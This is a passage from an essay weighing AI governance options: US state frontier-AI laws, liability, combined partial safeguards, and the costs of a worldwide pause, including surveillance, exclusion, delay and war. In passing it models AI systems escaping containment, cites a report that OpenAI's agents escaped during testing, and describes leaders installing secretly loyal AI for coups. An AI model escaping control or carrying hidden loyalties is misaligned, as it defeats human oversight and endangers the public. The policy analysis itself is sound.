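A country can restrain its own developers without waiting for others, and in the United States, several states have begun to do so. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), three state laws impose these duties on developers of the most advanced models:

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
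|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

These laws should make failures harder to hide, and the audits in Illinois go further than the promises companies made in Seoul in 2024. But none of the duties in the table limits how capable a model may become, so a company could comply with all three laws and still build a superintelligence. The penalties are also small. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company the law covers.

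Reporting is also difficult to get right. After the Hugging Face break-in, the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warned that state laws might be inadequate for similar events. The EU act's reporting requirement has important gaps too, though the act lets European regulators share what they learn with American ones.

Lawmakers could also make developers pay for the harm their systems cause. Buterin likes liability because it does not depend on guessing how the technology will develop. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, but DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for about $6 million. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful whatever its model cost. Buterin would extend it beyond developers to users and the companies that sell AI services. He would perhaps even include the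 owners of equipment that an AI system hacks, so that they secure it.

Liability works badly for the largest disasters, because a company can lose no more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $5 billion, so it has only a tenth of the incentive it should have to reduce the risk.

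No government can use its laws to stop a laboratory in another country from training a dangerous model, or to find every private copy of one. Buterin adds that governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules, although he thinks militaries are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence. If the American and Chinese governments each put binding limits on both companies and militaries, their laws could cover nearly everyone able to build a superintelligence soon. That would be complete coordination without a treaty, at least for a few years, but each country has a reason to wait for the other to act first.

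### Do partial measures add up?

None of these measures has to succeed alone. In the original example, three moderate successes together would reduce the danger enormously:

| What changes | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
| Defences improve, so that only one escape in ten ends in catastrophe | 10% |
| Alignment improves, so that each system has a 1% chance of escaping | 5% |
| National laws stop eight of the ten developers | 10% |
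| All three | 0.2% |

A treaty might not do as well. If a ban had a 20 percent chance of collapsing and returning the world to its original level of risk, the risk of catastrophe would be 8 percent. So the claim that only universal restraint can prevent a catastrophe is too strong.

The figure of 0.2 percent is far too optimistic because it assumes that the measures fail independently. Developers who use the same alignment methods would probably see them fail in the same way, and a superintelligence clever enough to defeat those methods might also defeat the defences. If there were a 5 percent chance of such a failure, the risk could not fall much below 5 percent however many measures governments added. A ban avoids this problem as long as it holds, because nobody builds the system.

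People who think a shared failure of this kind is very unlikely can reasonably hope that AI will go well with partial coordination. But anyone who puts the chance at 5 percent, and considers that an unacceptable risk of human extinction, has good reason to want everyone to stop until researchers know more.

### The argument from AI's benefits so far

AI has already done a lot of good without any global coordination. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Lancet* on a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening in about 106,000 women. Radiologists who used AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

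Sweden didn't need any other country's permission or restraint to get these benefits. If the software had missed tumours, Swedish patients would have been harmed, and their doctors would have had good reason to stop using it. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about nuclear technology. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because a badly run power station mainly endangers the people who live near it. When the harm from a technology falls mainly on the country using it, that country has its own reason to be careful, and the world doesn't need a common limit.

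The trial provides very little evidence about superintelligence. People who expect superintelligence to be disastrous and people who expect it to be harmless could both have predicted that AI would get good at reading scans, so the trial's success gives neither group a reason to change its mind. A long record of accidents that the world survived would be better evidence if AI improved in small steps and each new system behaved much like the last. It would be much weaker evidence if capabilities jumped suddenly, or if earlier systems had done little harm only because they were too weak to do more.

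Software that reads mammograms is also far from superintelligence, so countries could keep many of AI's benefits under a ban like the one in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft. But any cures that only a superintelligence could find would have to wait.

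## What complete coordination could cost

Complete coordination would have drawbacks besides postponed cures, even if every country kept its word. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute concedes that its plan would end America's technological lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, hurt industry and financial markets, and open some paths to authoritarian rule. It judges that racing to build superintelligence would be worse and would carry a greater risk of authoritarian rule.

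### A world government with no rivals

A body that can stop AI everywhere has to monitor every data centre and overrule any government that refuses. The economist Bryan Caplan fears that such powers could lead to a lasting tyranny. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), he points out that the Soviet and Maoist regimes were secure while they starved millions of people, and softened when conditions were better. He concludes that they softened because new leaders lost faith in the system, largely after seeing that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could prevent this by cutting off contact with other countries, but it would then fall behind them.

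People living under a totalitarian world government would have no freer country to envy, and the government would have no rival to fall behind. Caplan adds that brain scans might one day expose doubters in the ruling party, and that life extension might keep a dictator in power indefinitely. He estimates a 5 percent chance that such a government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. His estimate drops to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25 percent if it falls to one.

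These numbers are guesses, but they help in judging how much weight to give the objection. A treaty does not in itself reduce the number of countries, but Caplan worries that an agency strong enough to do its job would slowly grow into a government. Suppose an AI agency raised the chance of a single world government by 10 percentage points. By his figures, that would add about 2.5 points to the risk of lasting totalitarianism. Someone who thinks lasting totalitarianism would be as bad as extinction should still want the agency if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 2.5 points. Caplan accepts the principle, but he thinks people often exaggerate the dangers that seem to call for drastic action.

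An uncoordinated race might concentrate power more quickly. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order. *AI-enabled coups*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, warns that leaders could replace them with AI systems loyal only to those leaders, even in an established democracy. Someone could also give an AI system a secret loyalty that others would struggle to detect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that hackers or insiders could seize control of an automated army.

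Caplan doubted that one country could use a breakthrough in AI to subjugate the rest, because he expected modern communications to spread the secret too soon. His argument is less reassuring if rivals also need billions of dollars' worth of chips to use the secret. A ban would protect against this route to tyranny because nobody would have the necessary AI system, whereas a single world project would build that system and then have to keep it out of the wrong hands.

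Inspection powers could themselves be abused. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, traced six AI systems used under different political regimes, including those of the United States and China. They found that officials had used administrative data for law enforcement and political punishment. Centralised systems often escaped formal oversight, especially in security and military institutions, while fragmented ones left it unclear who was accountable. Splitting an AI inspectorate among several countries would therefore not be enough to prevent abuse. A register of large data centres contains little about ordinary citizens, but interviews with researchers and searches of small buildings would reveal much more. If algorithms kept improving, inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters, so enforcing the same limit would require more surveillance each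 year.

### Countries left outside

Under the institute's draft, only the United States and China would sit on the governing council at first, partly because a small group can change the rules quickly. Other countries might resent taking orders from the two that created most of the danger, though the ban would bind those two as well while it lasted. They would have more to fear if the United States and China later built a superintelligence together. Unlike a monopoly on nuclear weapons, which limits what other countries can destroy, a monopoly on superintelligence could limit what they can invent.

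Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a way for countries to share votes and profits in such a project, though the members would mostly be democracies at first. The proposal is modelled on Intelsat, through which many countries jointly owned communications satellites. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and eight other founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries that agreed to stop training frontier models, half of it divided equally and half by population. The remaining 23 percent would be for sale.

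This would give most countries very little. If 180 countries with a combined 7 billion people qualified for the reserved 10 percent, a country of 100 million people would own about 0.1 percent of the project. If the project made $1 trillion a year, that country's share would be about $1 billion, or $10 a person. Its stake would also be far below the 1 percent required for a seat on the board. The founders would together hold 67 percent, just enough for the two-thirds majority that major decisions require.

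Forethought concedes that the project's founding group would be unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but thinks nothing fairer may be feasible. Countries that stopped training frontier models would get cheap access to the project's AI and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Every founder would have a switch that could shut down the project's data centres, so the United States could not easily take them over.

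Even these terms are an improvement for a country that would otherwise face an American or Chinese monopoly. They look worse to a country that expects developers to keep releasing open-weight models, because it could then have much of the technology within months without joining an agreement. Both countries have reason to demand a larger share, but only the second has much reason to prefer no agreement.

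### What a year of waiting costs

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. If a safe superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths, each year of delay would mean tens of millions of people dying who could have been saved. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

In his simplest model, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 more with it. The second figure is how long people would live on average if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching raises life expectancy if its chance of killing everyone is below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, that limit would be 33 percent.

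But people can also wait while safety research lowers the risk. Suppose a launch today would have a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and a successful launch would save everyone still alive. The table shows the chance that a person alive today would survive both the wait and the launch. The yearly fall in risk is a percentage of the remaining risk.

| People who die each year of the wait | Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch now | Wait 1 year | Wait 3 years | Wait 10 years |
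|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1% | 80% | 78% | 75% | 64% |
| 2.5% | 10% | 80% | 80% | 79% | 72% |
| 2.5% | 50% | 80% | 88% | 90% | 78% |
| 0.76% | 10% | 80% | 81% | 83% | 86% |

In the second row, a year of research cuts the risk from 20 to 18 percent, but 2.5 percent of people die during that year. The chance of surviving both is 0.975 × 0.82, still almost exactly 80 percent. The full model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also counts the ordinary years people live while they wait. In that model, the best time to launch is immediately in the first case, after about eight months in the second and after 2.6 years in the third.

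Bostrom's 2.5 percent death rate is too high for a short delay. He chose a constant rate that gives people 40 more years on average, which implies about 205 million deaths in the first year. The actual figure is only 62 million, about 0.76 percent of the world's 8.2 billion people, because most people are not yet old. At that rate, a ten-year wait is better than a launch today, as the last row shows. The 86 percent is slightly too high because today's population would die faster as it aged, but the correction is far too small to change the result.

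The answer also depends on whose lives count. If every life counts equally, another year of waiting is worthwhile as long as it saves more lives from a failed launch than the 62 million lost during that year. If only the 8.2 billion people alive today count and the risk falls by 10 percent a year, waiting remains worthwhile for about nine years. If a hundred times as many future people also count, it remains worthwhile for about 53 years. But other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics, could end humanity during the wait. If they had a combined 0.1 percent chance of doing so each year, the best wait would shrink to about 28 years.

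Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations and does not present his results as policy advice. He notes that even among people alive today, the old and the sick would benefit from an earlier launch than the young and healthy would. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the paper also ignores what people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Holding every developer back until a majority agreed would itself require complete coordination, at least for a time.

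Fewer people might die waiting for superintelligence if medicine improved without it. Bostrom calculates that if people soon aged 90 percent more slowly, they would be less likely to die during a 50-year wait than they now are during a ten-year wait. A ban that left medical AI legal might help slow aging, though he expects clinical trials to delay the benefits.

Delaying medical advances would do more harm than delaying economic growth. If more capable AI would have raised the world's growth rate from 3 to 4 percent a year, a ten-year delay would leave the economy about 9 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been. The economy could make up that loss later, but people who died waiting for a cure could not benefit when it arrived.

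All of this assumes that waiting makes a launch safer. Bostrom warns that if chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI might advance explosively once the pause ended. He would rather developers moved quickly until a system is ready and then paused for months or a few years before deploying it, because researchers would learn most from the finished system. That is sensible if they can contain the system while they study it, but the pause would come too late if the system could escape during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

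### Bombing a data centre to keep the peace

The institute's draft allows bombing an illegal data centre as a last resort. If the data centre belonged to a nuclear power, bombing it could start the kind of war that an agreement is supposed to prevent. Even a member that followed the rules would be in danger if another country wrongly thought it was cheating.

Suppose that each year there is a 2 percent chance that one superpower will mistakenly conclude that the other has a secret project. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 45 percent. Inspections that reduced the yearly chance to 0.2 percent would lower the 30-year chance to 6 percent. The danger therefore depends on how long the agreement lasts and how well its inspections work.

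Without an agreement, the same countries would still have reason to fear each other's data centres and would still be able to attack them. Forethought suggests that other countries might threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war if the United States pursued AGI alone. Without inspectors, they would have to rely on spies, who would probably make more mistakes. But a treaty that authorises strikes could make a government more willing to order one.

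An agreement does not have to authorise force. Finke assumes that the great powers could not stop each other's projects, so a country that cheated would mainly risk its reputation. If one side lost confidence, it could withdraw and start building again, which could restart the race. Such an agreement would be much less likely than one backed by force to start a war over a mistaken accusation, but it would also deter cheating less.

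### When everyone makes the same mistake

Countries can learn from one another's mistakes only if their policies differ. Caplan gives this as one reason to keep governments separate. Another is that governments have to treat people well to keep them and their money from leaving. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* likewise warns that people could not "vote with their feet" against a government that ruled everywhere.

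People could not escape a worldwide limit on AI by moving to another country. The institute's drafters admit that nobody knows how large a training run has to be before it produces a dangerous system. If they set the ceiling too high, a disaster could happen even with every country following the rules. If they set it too low, the whole world would lose useful AI, and no country could show that a higher ceiling was safe.

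Variety is most valuable in research, where one success can help everybody. If ten laboratories each tried a different method of controlling AI, and each method had an independent 20 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one would succeed is 89 percent, compared with 20 percent if they all tried the same method. This doesn't justify letting ten laboratories test their methods by building superintelligences, because a single failure could kill everyone. A global ceiling could leave laboratories free to try different methods on weaker systems, and governments free to try different rules for ordinary AI. The draft's single list of approved training techniques would take away some of that freedom.

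### How scope and duration change the costs

Every pause causes delay, but its other drawbacks depend much more on how many countries it covers and how long it lasts. In the least intrusive kind Bostrom describes, a leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. This kind of pause needs no inspectors and ends when a rival catches up. In early 2026, however, he thought it was unclear who was ahead and estimated that any lead was a few months. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, both countries could suspend large training runs for a limited time, perhaps with inspectors to confirm that their biggest data centres were idle.

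| Cost | A few months' pause by the United States and China | Worldwide limits for a fixed term | Permanent worldwide limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated power | Small, since inspectors watch only the largest sites | Larger, since they also search for hidden chips | Largest, since they have to find ever smaller clusters |
| Exclusion of other countries | Little change | Depends on who gets votes and access | Unfair terms could last indefinitely |
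| Delay | Months | Years | Anything that requires superintelligence never arrives |
| War over enforcement | Low, since either side can simply resume | Higher, especially if members may use force | Accumulates for as long as members may use force |
| A shared mistake | Short-lived | Members can correct it at renewal | Hard to notice or correct |

A temporary limit could also become permanent without anyone intending it. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. When the launch date arrives, people may decide to wait a little longer, and do the same at the next date. Competition would normally end these delays, but a single international body might have no competitors.

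The United States and the Soviet Union gave their 1972 treaty on missile defences unlimited duration, but Finke notes that the United States withdrew in 2002, saying that the treaty hindered its defence against terrorists and rogue states. By contrast, no member has ever withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, which also has unlimited duration. A ban on superintelligence would be more likely to last if governments came to see the technology as they see anthrax, and more likely to end early if they came to see it as an essential defence.
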